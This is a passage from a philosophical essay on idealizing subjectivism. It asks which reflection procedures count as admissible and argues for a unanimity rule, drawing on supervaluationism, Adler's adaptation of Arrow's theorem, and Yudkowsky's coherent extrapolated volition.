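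Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between peach and licorice ice cream. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that they would have no independent personality left with which to prefer one.

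Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, and that the problem disappears if full information means everything the person can know. Gwern objects that the 1994 argument depends on the premise that an ideal judge must never err, a standard no ethical system could meet.

These objections do less harm to supervaluationism than to a theory that needs one all-knowing adviser. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. On the definitions used here, it would be indeterminate which is better. P can include both a procedure with a sheltered youth and one with an adventurous youth, even though each lacks something the other has. But the objections do show that admissibility can't require complete acquaintance with every possible life,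 because P would then be empty. A more sensible, weaker requirement is that a procedure should correct the judge's factual mistakes and supply as much relevant information as a single course of reflection can hold.

Even requiring that the judge be informed may be too much for some judges. Carlsmith imagines a person who has little interest in the truth and would modify themselves to preserve comforting falsehoods if they could. Requiring information overrides one of this person's actual preferences. Most people will be happy to override it, but they are then no longer neutral about what the judge cares about.

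### Vividness and a cool head

A person can know a fact without feeling its force. Carlsmith's Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would want to donate if he imagined more vividly what it means to save those lives. But a more vivid impression would hinder Ernesto, who is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He would want to cut it off if he could step back and consider the matter dispassionately.

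A rule in favour of vividness therefore helps Denny and hurts Ernesto, and a rule in favour of detachment does the reverse. A rule requiring the right amount of each would have to define "right" as whatever leads to saving the lives and losing the hand. Sobel's standard of accuracy does somewhat better. It uses Henry Sidgwick's idea of a perfect forecast that is emotional as well as intellectual, which would cover years of life without a hand as well as the minutes of pain. But it leaves open how long the judge should dwell on each part.

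Because Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy repeatedly exposes a person to the facts, it looks uncomfortably like deconditioning. Brandt replied that a desire counts as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would *actually* weaken it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* objects that "would actually" is as hypothetical as what it was meant to exclude. Constant repetition of nearly any fact might weaken a desire, whether or not the fact is a reason against it.

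Acquaintance is also what makes people favor the bliss machine. Addicts know better than anybody what their drug is like, but few people think this makes them the best judges of whether to take it. A reflection procedure could instead let the judge know everything about the machine, including how much they would come to love it, without entering it. Anton Tupa, whose dissertation Gwern discusses, argues that a judge can assess a life from knowledge about it and doesn't have to adopt its point of view. But it would be arbitrary to apply this rule only to experiences that the judge already distrusts. If it applied to all experiences, somebody who had never heard music would have to judge a musical civilization from a description.

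### Coherence

Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays money to swap her tickets round the circle. Any procedure that ends in a ranking must discard at least one of these preferences. If it discards exactly one, there are three possible results:

- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York
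- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco

Coherence doesn't favour any of the three rankings. If all three are admissible, no city is determinately better than another, since each pair of cities appears in both orders among them. Carlsmith stipulates that Francene would settle on the first ranking if she thought about the money she was losing, but that is a fact about her rather than a requirement of coherence.

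Coherence can't separate reflection from brainwashing either. A mind that wants only to maximize suffering can be coherent, and the egoist novel may well leave its readers with more coherent values than they had before. It also isn't obvious that coherence should be compulsory. Carlsmith asks why it should be able to eliminate other values when it could be one value among many, though he thinks there is more to say in its defence. The definitions of determinate verdicts require each procedure to end in values consistent enough to rank futures. That is a practical reason to require some coherence, but not a reason to think that the most coherent result is the most faithful to the judge.

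### Persuasion that depends on content

Carlsmith also considers a test on which a step in reflection is legitimate only if it depends on the content of what the judge learns. Suppose Bob is such a fiery orator that he could convince his audience of anything. The audience should then distrust whatever he has convinced them of, because he could have convinced them of the opposite just as easily. The same goes for a pattern of pixels that could instil any belief.

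The test excludes too much. People grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown attached to others if they had been born elsewhere, but few would call this a corruption of their values. The usual reason for distrusting Bob also doesn't apply here. Bob can convince people of anything, so when he argues that two and two make five, their agreement is poor evidence that he is right. But when he argues about values, the idealizing subjectivist recognizes no independent truth that people could be wrong about.

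The test also excludes too little. It admits the egoist novel, because the novel works through its content and an arbitrary message would not have the same effect. The bliss machine is harder to classify. It could presumably make people devoted to whatever it rewarded, as Bob could, but much the same is true of the pleasures that attach people to their friends. The test is most useful for detecting crude manipulation, which the hard cases don't involve.

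### Where the standard could come from

Carlsmith considers three sources for a standard: something independent of the judge's attitudes, the judge's actual attitudes, and the attitudes the judge would have after idealization.

An independent standard would be the most authoritative. Full information is the best candidate, since a fully informed judge has nothing left to learn about the world. But information does not settle conflicts like Harriet's, so this standard leaves too much open. Carlsmith discusses Nick Beckstead's suggestion that judges borrow methods of reasoning that work where accuracy can be checked, as in physics or statistics. On this view, if simple theories tend to be true in physics, simplicity should count in ethics too. Carlsmith sees no reason to keep using a method valued for its accuracy where there is nothing to be accurate about.

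Also requiring good character would leave fewer admissible procedures, but only by building values into the requirements. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), considers an ideal observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient, and grants that this version needs an independent account of the virtues. A theory that uses reflection to determine what is valuable can't presuppose that account.

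An independent standard may also lose its connection to the judge. Carlsmith imagines enhancing a dog called Fido until it knows everything. It would be strange for Fido's owner to ask this being whether to put the actual Fido down, and humans' own enhanced versions would have authority over them only if humans differed from Fido in some relevant way. Rosati thinks that a person's fully informed adviser could become similarly disconnected from that person. In an example from Norlin's review, a person freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed adviser must empathize with the friends to know how this feels to them. If the person lacks this empathy, she may be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self.

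The judge's *actual* attitudes would keep the connection. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the underlying intuition that the ends by which we evaluate a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. Sarch (2010) questions a strong version of this, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments shows that a thing can benefit a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Sobel points out that unfamiliar advice need not be alienating. For example, a visitor who asks locals where to eat does not feel threatened by the thought of acquiring their preferences.

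Suppose, then, that a procedure is admissible if the judge now endorses it. The judge may be torn between procedures, and Carlsmith compares settling this by ideal reflection to a group that disagrees about voting systems and decides to vote on the matter using the best one. Supervaluation helps here, since a judge torn between two procedures can put both in P. It doesn't help with Carlsmith's other complaint, that present attitudes about procedures escape all criticism. Someone may now endorse a method that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much, or be quite happy to look at the whirling pixels. Other people want to say that this person is making a mistake about how to reflect, and the person might one day agree, but no such mistake is possible if present endorsement is the standard.

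In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu suggests a partial remedy in reply to Rosati, who thinks that full-information accounts cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu argues that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivational system. A judge whose ideals include open-mindedness could therefore criticize a method that locks in beliefs by appealing only to their present attitudes, though a judge without such an ideal could not.

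The claim that this judge wouldn't endorse the method after proper reflection appeals to the judge's *idealized* attitudes, so it is circular unless something else determines what proper reflection is. One could require only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that people who have been through it approve of it, but Carlsmith considers this too easy to satisfy. A brainwasher who turns somebody into a paperclip maximizer can easily get the victim to describe the process as seeing the light, and the victim has a good reason to approve of it, since it has led to more paperclips. The egoist novel and the bliss machine pass for the same reason.

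Self-ratification might still be worth requiring as a minimum, because it would exclude procedures that leave people horrified at what has happened to them. Requiring procedures to ratify one another adds little, since those that end in egoism might all ratify one another. If each check needs a further check, the checking never ends, which is one reason to doubt that P has a definite boundary.

### Must firm verdicts survive?

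None of the criteria so far concerns the judge's firmest convictions about particular futures. Suppose the judge is certain that future B, in which people labour miserably for the sake of growth, is bad. An obvious way to keep brainwashing out of P would be to require every admissible procedure to preserve this verdict, just as every admissible cutoff for "heap" must count a million grains as a heap.

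But B would then be determinately bad by stipulation, and the procedures' agreement would give the judge no information, since any that disagreed would already have been excluded. Enoch's suspicion that idealizers rig their conditions would also be fair. A slaveholder who was certain that a world without slavery would be a disaster could protect that verdict in the same way. Sobel denies that looking at a theory's results must involve an independent standard, though he doesn't argue the point in that article. Perhaps a judge may use firm verdicts as some evidence about which procedures have gone wrong. Excluding every procedure that contradicts any firm verdict goes much further, and for a judge like Giovanni, whose firm verdicts contradict each other, it would leave P empty.

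But if admissible procedures may overturn any verdict, no verdict is guaranteed. If even one admissible procedure led to values that approve of miserable labour, it would be indeterminate whether B is bad. Carlsmith accepts that idealizing subjectivism must allow for some coherent agents who are indifferent to agony or who maximize suffering, and who make no mistake by their own standards. Whether legitimate reflection could turn an ordinary person into such an agent is a question about human psychology. It seems unlikely, but that will not reassure a judge who wants certainty that torture is bad.

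This second option is less bad than it sounds. A verdict without a guarantee may still be determinate, and the judge can then learn something from the agreement behind it. But the option depends heavily on the criteria for P, which have so far failed to exclude even the novel.

### Steps the present self would accept

A middle position allows a procedure to overturn a firm verdict, but only by steps that the present self would accept. A procedure here is a sequence of steps, each of which gives the judge a fact, an argument or an experience, or settles a conflict. Alfred would accept learning what Doggo is, even though it ends his concern for Doggo's happiness. Cindy would accept examining the implications of average utilitarianism more closely, even though it leads her to give the view up. Neither would accept a blow to the head that had the same effect.

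The outcome depends on what the present self knows when accepting a step. If the altruist is told only that the next step is to read a good novel with no falsehoods in it, they will probably accept, and the procedure will end in egoism. They will probably refuse if they are also told where the novel leads. A present self who always knows where a step leads can protect any verdict by refusing every step that threatens it, which restores the veto for firm verdicts.

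It seems best for the present self to know how a step works but not which verdicts it will change. Many judges would refuse to let a machine flood their brain with reward until they valued little else, without asking what they would then think of any particular future. Many would agree to read a novel that describes a way of life so well that they feel its attraction, though some would hesitate. This gives a reason to treat the machine and the novel differently, while leaving the novel a borderline case for some judges, which seems right.

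The present self has to accept the procedure, not just the self at each stage, because a long series of small changes, each welcome to the person about to undergo it, could end almost anywhere. This requirement makes very long procedures a problem, since the present self can't understand the later steps. Galaxy Joe's reasons, for example, involve concepts that ordinary Joe does not have.

Carlsmith finds it easier to trust an alternative he sometimes imagines, a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and observe other people's lives with unlimited patience. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. If it said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He then lets the ghost make copies of itself, invite other people in, and eventually found a civilization in which crowds of copies watch over anyone who tries a risky modification. At first he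 would defer to this civilization. As it grows stranger, he becomes less confident in it, and deciding whether it has gone wrong becomes more a matter of choice than of discovery. A judge who adopts the middle position would probably admit the lone ghost readily and be unsure about the civilization's later centuries. Carlsmith thinks some conservatism about idealization may be reasonable for anyone.

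### What happens when the set grows

A simple result shows what is at stake in drawing the boundary. Let P and Q be sets of procedures, each with at least one member, and let every procedure in P also be in Q. Then any future that is determinately good relative to the larger set Q is determinately good relative to P. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose that *v*ₚ(*x*) > 0 for every *p* in Q.
2. Every *p* in P is also in Q, so *v*ₚ(*x*) > 0 for every *p* in P.

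The same proof works for "determinately bad", with < in place of >, and for "determinately better", with *v*ₚ(*x*) > *v*ₚ(*y*). Enlarging the set of admissible procedures can remove determinate verdicts but never add any. This property is called *monotonicity*.

The four futures from the earlier table illustrate this. Add a procedure p5, which takes the judge through the bliss machine. Gwern leaves some weaker arguments out of the reconstruction of the 1994 article, including the suggestion that an idealized self might find us so pathetic that it wished us dead. The suggestion still makes a useful example, so let p5 lead the judge to think that anything short of machine bliss is worse than nothing. It gives A a score of −1, B −9, C −3 and D −2. Here are the verdicts for several choices of P:

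| Admissible procedures | A: strange flourishing | B: miserable labour | C: unconscious culture | D: static comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 to p5 | indeterminate | bad | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| p1 to p4 | good | bad | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| p1, p2, p4 | good | bad | indeterminate | good |
| p1, p3 | good | bad | good | indeterminate |
| p1 only | good | bad | good | good |

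If p5 is admitted, A no longer has a verdict. Conversely, a judge who wants to call the unconscious culture (C) determinately good need only dismiss p2 and p4 as corruptions, while a rival who dismisses p1 and p3 instead will find C determinately bad. Two judges can reach opposite verdicts like these only when their sets of admissible procedures have none in common, because a shared procedure would have to score the same future both above and below zero. Judges whose sets overlap can still differ, but only in that one may have a verdict where the other has none.

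If P, the set of admissible procedures, is too wide, no future is determinately good or bad. In the extreme case, every procedure in P has a counterpart that ends in exactly the opposite values. If P is too narrow, there are many determinate verdicts, but they only repeat the judge's prejudices. This error is more insidious because having many verdicts looks like success. A slaveholder, for example, doesn't have to protect any verdict openly. He can describe sympathy for slaves as an emotional bias and exclude every procedure that leaves room for it.

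Sobel's ice cream test suggests choosing the procedures before looking at what they imply. The choice can't be fully blind, since people can often guess where a line of reflection will lead, as the slaveholder surely could. But a judge can at least justify each exclusion without mentioning the verdict, and then check whether the same reason would exclude any procedures whose results the judge likes. If strong reward signals disqualify the bliss machine, they may also disqualify a procedure that relies on the pleasures of family life.

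Monotonicity also helps a judge who can't decide whether to admit a procedure. A determinate verdict that holds for a set of procedures also holds for every subset, so the judge can include the doubtful procedure and see which verdicts remain. B is bad with or without p5, so the judge can condemn it without deciding whether the bliss machine enlightens people or corrupts them. The verdict on A depends on whether p5 is included, so the judge has to settle that question first.

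## Why require unanimity rather than a majority or an average

Under a unanimity rule, one exception among a thousand admissible procedures prevents a determinate verdict. Committees and electorates rarely accept such a demanding rule. They vote or add up scores, and a judge whose procedures give different verdicts could do the same.

### Averages

In the earlier table, the scores under p1 to p4 average 5.5 for A (strange flourishing), −7 for B (miserable labour), 2 for C (the unconscious culture) and 2.5 for D (static comfort). Averaging therefore gives every future a verdict, with A, C and D good, B bad, and D slightly better than C.

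Averaging requires a common unit, and the procedures have none. Suppose we multiply all the scores under p2 by ten. The futures keep their order under p2, and the same ones score above the empty future, so the new scores represent the judge's values as well as the old ones did. But C's average is now (9 − 10 + 2 − 2)/4 = −0.25, so the verdict on the unconscious culture changes from good to bad.

A judge could try to fix the units by a rule, such as setting the distance between the best and worst futures on the list to one under every procedure. C's average is then about 0.1, so C is good. If the judge then adds an unconscious machine civilization so vast that it scores 91 under p1, with middling scores under the other procedures, the distance between best and worst under p1 grows from 18 to 100. C's nine points under p1 shrink from 0.5 to 0.09 and its average falls just below zero, so adding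 another future to the list has changed C from good to bad.

Some verdicts don't depend on the units. All of A's scores are positive, so its average stays positive however much the judge stretches or shrinks the scale of each procedure. For C, the judge can make the average positive or negative by magnifying p1 or p2. More generally, if no procedure gives a future exactly zero, that future is determinately good if and only if its average is positive in every choice of units. If the judge stops relying on units that nothing justifies, averaging therefore supports only the verdicts on which all the procedures agree.

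### Majorities

Voting avoids the problem of units, because a vote counts only whether each score is above or below zero. D, the static world, is good under three of the four procedures, so it counts as good under majority rule. C is tied two to two.

Voting goes wrong when the judge compares futures in pairs. Keep p1 and p2, and add a procedure p6 that leads the judge to value stability above everything else and to distrust strange forms of life. Suppose the three procedures rank A, C and D like this:

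| Rank | p1 | p2 | p6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | A | D |
| Second | A | D | C |
| Third | D | C | A |

C ranks above A under p1 and p6, A ranks above D under p1 and p2, and D ranks above C under p2 and p6. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle. Each procedure on its own yields a consistent ranking, yet a judge who follows the majority is in the position of Francene, who kept paying to swap her holiday tickets in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this "paradox of voting" in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*.

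Any threshold short of unanimity can produce a circular ranking. Suppose ten futures are arranged in a ring, and each of ten procedures starts its ranking at a different future and continues round the ring. Nine of the ten procedures then rank each future above the next, so a rule that requires 90 per cent agreement produces a circle. With a hundred futures and a hundred procedures, so does a rule that requires 99 per cent. A unanimity rule cannot produce a circle, because each procedure's ranking is transitive. If every procedure ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, then every procedure ranks *x* above *z*.

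### Adler's theorem

A more sophisticated rule might still do better than voting or averaging. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two people and three options, no method that meets a few modest conditions can turn every combination of complete individual rankings into a complete collective ranking. John Weymark showed in 1984 that some methods do meet these conditions if the collective ranking may have gaps, but that only one meets a slightly stronger set. Adler adapts this work to metaethics to determine what is morally better when idealized advisors disagree.

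Adler assumes a finite group of at least two advisors, all of them rational, well informed and impartial. Each advisor ranks a set of alternatives. The ranking must be transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. A *profile* is a list of all the advisors' rankings, and an aggregation rule turns each possible profile into one moral ranking, which must also be transitive and may also have gaps. The rule has to cover possible profiles as well as the actual one because Adler thinks of it as something like a law of nature. A chemical law covers what would happen if we dropped this packet of salt into that glass, and a moral rule should likewise cover what would be better if the advisors' preferences were different.

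He then imposes four conditions:

- *Weak Pareto*: if every advisor strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is morally better than *y*.
- *Intermediate Pareto*: if every advisor ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, then *x* is at least as good as *y*.
- *Anonymity*: if the advisors swap rankings among themselves, the moral ranking stays the same.
- *Independence*: how *x* compares with *y* depends only on how each advisor ranks those two.

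Finally, suppose that any combination of rankings can occur, an assumption known as Universal Domain. Adler proves that if there are more than two alternatives, the only rule that meets all four conditions is the unanimity rule. Under this rule, *x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if every advisor ranks *x* at least as high as *y*.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some group of advisors can make one alternative better than another when everybody outside the group prefers the opposite. The group then has the same power over every other pair.
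2. It follows that there is exactly one group whose members can settle any pair when they agree, and can each block a result when they don't. If a member strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *y* cannot count as at least as good as *x*.
3. By Anonymity, no advisor can have a power that others lack, so this group contains everyone.
4. An advisor who leaves *x* and *y* unranked can also block. Suppose *x* counted as at least as good as *y* anyway. Bring in a third alternative, *z*, placed so that every advisor ranks *y* against *z* just as they rank *x* against *y*, and let the advisor with the gap strictly prefer *z* to *x*. The matching pattern makes *y* at least as good as *z*, so by transitivity *x* is at least as good as *z*. But the advisor who prefers *z* to *x* can block that.
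5. So *x* is at least as good as *y* only if every advisor ranks it so. Intermediate Pareto supplies the converse.

On this rule, *x* is better than *y* if at least one advisor strictly prefers it and all the others rank it at least as high. This is slightly easier to satisfy than the definition of "determinately better", which requires *x* to score strictly higher under every procedure. Adler notes that a wider family of rules remains possible if he replaces intermediate Pareto with the weaker condition that alternatives are equally good when every advisor is indifferent between them. One of these rules matches the stricter definition. Under every rule in the family, *x* and *y* are incomparable when two advisors have opposite strict preferences about them.

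Few rules meet the conditions, largely because Universal Domain requires a rule to handle every possible profile of the advisors' rankings. Adler describes three options that are identical except that the first involves torturing no babies, the second ten and the third 100,000. He finds it hard to believe that any idealized advisor would prefer the third. If some profiles cannot occur, more rules meet the conditions. Majority voting does so if the number of advisors is odd and their rankings are complete and "single-peaked", which means that the alternatives fit on a line and each advisor likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. Majority voting also meets the conditions when there are only two alternatives, because a majority cycle needs at least three.

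A further condition, Across-Situation Ranking Consistency, can extend the unanimity rule to sets of alternatives for which Universal Domain is harder to believe. Under this condition, if the advisors' rankings of one set have the same pattern as their rankings of another, the two moral rankings must have the same pattern too. Universal Domain is easier to believe for three options that differ only in whether they cause physical injury, a loss of liberty, or pain. If it holds for at least one set of each size, the unanimity rule applies to those sets and, by consistency, to every other set with more than two members, including the one about torture.

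Dropping Independence allows other rules. The best known is the Borda rule, which gives an alternative one point for each alternative it beats in each ranking. In the original table of four futures, A gets 10 points, C and D get 7 each, and B gets none. Suppose we add E, an intricate civilization in constant agony, which scores 5 under p1, between C and D, and comes last under the other three procedures. C and D each gain three points from those procedures, but only C gains a point under p1, so C now has 11 points and D has 10. Adding E has made C better than D under the Borda rule.

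Adler thinks ordinary moral talk supports Independence. If a government is choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that makes them freer, it would be odd for the better choice to depend on whether it was also considering a health policy. But he also sees an indirect argument against Independence. The unanimity rule may make too many alternatives incomparable, and someone who finds this unacceptable might give up Independence despite its appeal.

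A more radical option is to count the strength of the advisors' preferences, as averaging does. Adler doubts that there are facts about how strong these preferences are. People say that curing Ron's headaches would make a bigger difference to his life than a larger television, but nobody says that a law on factory farming would leave a believer in animal rights more morally satisfied than a sceptic. He also holds that moral goodness can be ranked but has no degrees. This seems too quick, since people readily say that murder is much worse than theft. But even if moral goodness has degrees, averaging also needs a way to compare the size of a gap in one advisor's ranking with the size of a gap in another's.

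### From a community to one judge

Applying the theorem to P is an extra step, because P contains different ways for one judge to reflect rather than different people, like Adler's advisors. In *Theory choice and social choice*, Okasha (2011) provides a precedent for using Arrow's framework without voters by applying it to the criteria scientists use to choose between theories. He also explored a way around the theorem that Amartya Sen had proposed for voting, which is to supply richer information than rankings alone. Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticized the argument, and Okasha replied to both in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*.

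The two Pareto conditions carry over easily. If every legitimate way of reflecting would lead the judge to rank A above B, an idealizing subjectivist has no other standard by which A could fail to be better. Independence also seems right for fully described futures, since how A compares with D shouldn't depend on whether the judge has thought of E.

Anonymity is harder to defend. Adler justifies it by saying that the advisors' preferences constitute the moral facts, and that each advisor contributes equally. But procedures have no claim to equal treatment, and a judge may trust some more than others, as Carlsmith trusts his lone ghost more than the civilization it later founds. Dropping Anonymity still wouldn't allow majorities or averages, because the second step of the proof doesn't use it. There would still be a group of procedures that had to agree among themselves, and procedures outside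 the group could make a difference only where some procedure within it left two futures tied or unranked. In effect, the judge would be applying unanimity to a smaller P, or picking a single procedure if the group had only one member.

Universal Domain is the most doubtful of the assumptions. All the procedures in P start from the same person's attitudes, so many combinations of rankings presumably can't occur. The assumption is more plausible if one rule has to serve every possible judge, because starting attitudes vary so much. Somebody who wanted a different rule for each judge could escape the theorem, but would have to explain why two judges whose procedures show the same pattern of agreement should get different verdicts. (Adler also assumes a finite number of advisors, while procedures that differ by small degrees might be infinite in number.)

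So the theorem supports unanimity for a single judge but does not quite prove that the judge must adopt it. The simpler arguments assume less than the theorem does about which profiles can occur. The rescaling argument against averages assumes nothing about this, and the argument against majorities assumes only that a circular profile can occur.

### Gaps and indeterminacy

Adler's rule and the supervaluationist approach both require agreement, but they treat disagreement differently. Suppose future A ranks above future D under procedures p1, p2 and p3, but below it under p4. On Adler's rule, A and D are not comparable, so it is false that A is better and false that D is better. Piggins and Salles find this hard reading of disagreement in Sen's work on inequality. The supervaluationist holds that one of the two is better, because that is true under every procedure, but that it is indeterminate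 which one.

The difference matters most when the rankings under particular procedures have gaps of their own. Several situations then look the same on the unanimity rule but not on the supervaluationist approach:

| The procedures' rankings | Unanimity rule | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Some put A above D, others D above A | not comparable | determinately, one of them is better, but it is indeterminate which |
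| All leave A and D unranked | not comparable | determinately, neither is better and they are not equal |
| Some put A above D, others leave them unranked | not comparable | indeterminate whether A is better, but D determinately is not |

In the second row, the judge can learn definitely that any legitimate kind of reflection would leave A and D unranked. In the first row, each kind of reflection would rank them, but different kinds would rank them differently. A judge who recorded only "not comparable" would lose this distinction, and in the third row would also lose the fact that D is not the better future.

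### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a rule related to unanimity but looser. He asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its programmers don't trust their own moral views. His answer was that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, but only where these extrapolated wishes cohere.

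Three quantities affect how much a person's extrapolated wish counts. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when somebody has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It is close to what the supervaluationist calls disagreement among a judge's admissible procedures. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Galaxy Joe's world of mirrored machines is a long distance from ordinary Joe.

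Coherence between people then increases as more people agree, as they feel more strongly, and as their philosophy becomes more settled. A weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. This is closer to a weighted average than to unanimity, and it raises the same question about units, since somebody has to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Yudkowsky calls his quantities ad hoc and expects to replace them.

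Yudkowsky also requires more agreement to promote a specific future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The supervaluationist definitions have no such asymmetry, because "determinately good" and "determinately bad" both require complete agreement. They define what is good or bad, while Yudkowsky's rule is about what to do.

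Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky demoted them in the same essay. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' initial method with a better one. Requiring unanimity for decisions would make replacing it even harder. But the worry doesn't apply to requiring unanimity for verdicts, because calling a future indeterminate doesn't forbid anything.

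Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the main idea. Nearly everyone might agree on reflection that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and leave the choice of toppings alone. If no wishes cohered, Arbital recommends suspecting the extrapolation method. A supervaluationist should be more careful, because widespread indeterminacy might be the correct result, and a judge who keeps adjusting P until verdicts appear may only be recovering their own prejudices.

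The restatement also lets a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals prevent it, even if most people don't care. One model for this is a parliament, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each side can use its limited influence on the issues that matter most to it. A note added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in the model. Bargaining starts from a lottery that gives each party a chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 per cent chance of hell then outweighs everything the others could hope to gain from the lottery, so the 1 per cent can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Under a unanimity rule, the same people could block a determinate verdict for others, but they could not obtain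 one for themselves.

These proposals concern a whole population, but Yudkowsky has also applied the word "coherent" to one person. In a remark in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagines running the method on a single extrapolated human. The AI should act only on the coherent parts of what that person would want. Where the person's reflection could lead to more than one conclusion, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing between them. This is very close to how supervaluationism treats a single judge.

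Stuart Armstrong (2014) argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that all such views face a tension, because the more we extrapolate people's values, the harder it becomes to make them coherent. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but if each designed an ideal universe, the others would find it hellish. Armstrong suggests making humanity's wishes coherent first and extrapolating afterwards. One commenter replies that extrapolation would mostly replace abstract ideology with the anticipation of particular, lived situations, which might bring people closer together. If Armstrong is right, a judge who reflects for longer may end up with fewer determinate verdicts about far futures. Reversing the order would not obviously help, because the judge would have to reconcile conflicting attitudes before learning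 the facts and arguments that might show which of them to give up.

### One eccentric procedure

If 999 of a judge's 1,000 admissible procedures lead the judge to call A good and one does not, it is indeterminate whether A is good. This can look absurd, because one procedure seems to outweigh the other 999.

If the odd procedure corrupts the judge, the judge can exclude it as inadmissible. Otherwise, it is a legitimate way for this judge to reflect, and calling it eccentric only means that it is rare. But how rare it is depends on how the judge counts procedures. D is good under p1, p2 and p4 and bad under p3, so p3 looks like the exception. If the judge divides p3 into nine procedures that cover the same books in slightly different orders and end in the same values, D is good under only three of twelve procedures. Such duplicates never affect a unanimous verdict, because unanimity depends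 on which values the judge could reach, not on how many procedures lead to them.

Under unanimity, a lone dissenting procedure can only leave open whether a future is good or bad. Under averaging, a procedure with large enough scores can make a future bad overall even when every other procedure rates it good. Unanimity also lets a lone dissenter block a verdict of "bad" as easily as a verdict of "good", so the rule is more than caution about calling futures good.

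The objection is still partly right, because "indeterminate" covers both a 999-to-1 split and a 500-to-500 split, and a judge would surely want to know which it was.

### Degrees of agreement

Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, develop a version of supervaluation that records such differences. They give each precisification a weight between zero and one, called its *proximity*, and the weights add up to one. The degree of a statement is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. A supertrue statement has degree 1 and a superfalse one has degree 0. Simple counting, which Williams used to define degrees of determinacy, is the special case in which there are finitely many precisifications, all with the same weight.

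With procedures in place of precisifications and a weight of ¼ for each of p1 to p4, "A is good" has degree 1, "B is good" 0, "C is good" ½ and "D is good" ¾. The degrees behave like probabilities, so for any two statements S and T:

degree(S or T) = degree(S) + degree(T) − degree(S and T).

C and D are both good only under p1, so "C is good or D is good" has degree ½ + ¾ − ¼ = 1. This is correct because at least one of them is good under every procedure. Continuum-valued logic, a rival theory of degrees, gives an "or" statement the higher of its two parts' degrees, which here is only ¾. Iacona and Iaquinto reject that theory for much the same reason that Fine rejected a third truth value.

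A degree of ¾ for "D is good" measures how widely the procedures agree that D is good, not how good D is, so it doesn't mean that D is three-quarters as good as A. Two futures can both be good to degree 1 even if one is far better than the other, just as two people can both be clearly tall even if one is taller.

Graded supervaluation avoids some of the problems with averages and majorities. It needs no common unit of value, because it uses only whether each score is above zero. In the circular example, with equal weights, "C is better than A", "A is better than D" and "D is better than C" each have degree ⅔, but their conjunction has degree 0, so there is no contradiction. The ranking becomes circular only if the judge rounds the degrees up to plain verdicts. Iacona and Iaquinto discuss a similar case, a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Each ticket-holder will very likely lose, but it would be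 irrational to conclude that everyone will lose.

It is unclear what the weights should measure. For a vague word, they are supposed to measure how well a precisification fits the word's meaning. For reflection procedures, they could measure several things, which need not agree. If they measure how likely the judge is to follow each procedure, a habit of reading one newspaper could help to determine what is good. If they measure how much the judge trusts each procedure now, that trust would be protected from criticism. Measuring how legitimate each procedure is seems most promising, if legitimacy comes in degrees, but nobody has a scale for it. One commenter on the Arbital page lists similarly conflicting ways to weight people, such as equally, by their present influence, or with a share for everybody who has ever lived, and doubts that any is the obvious default.

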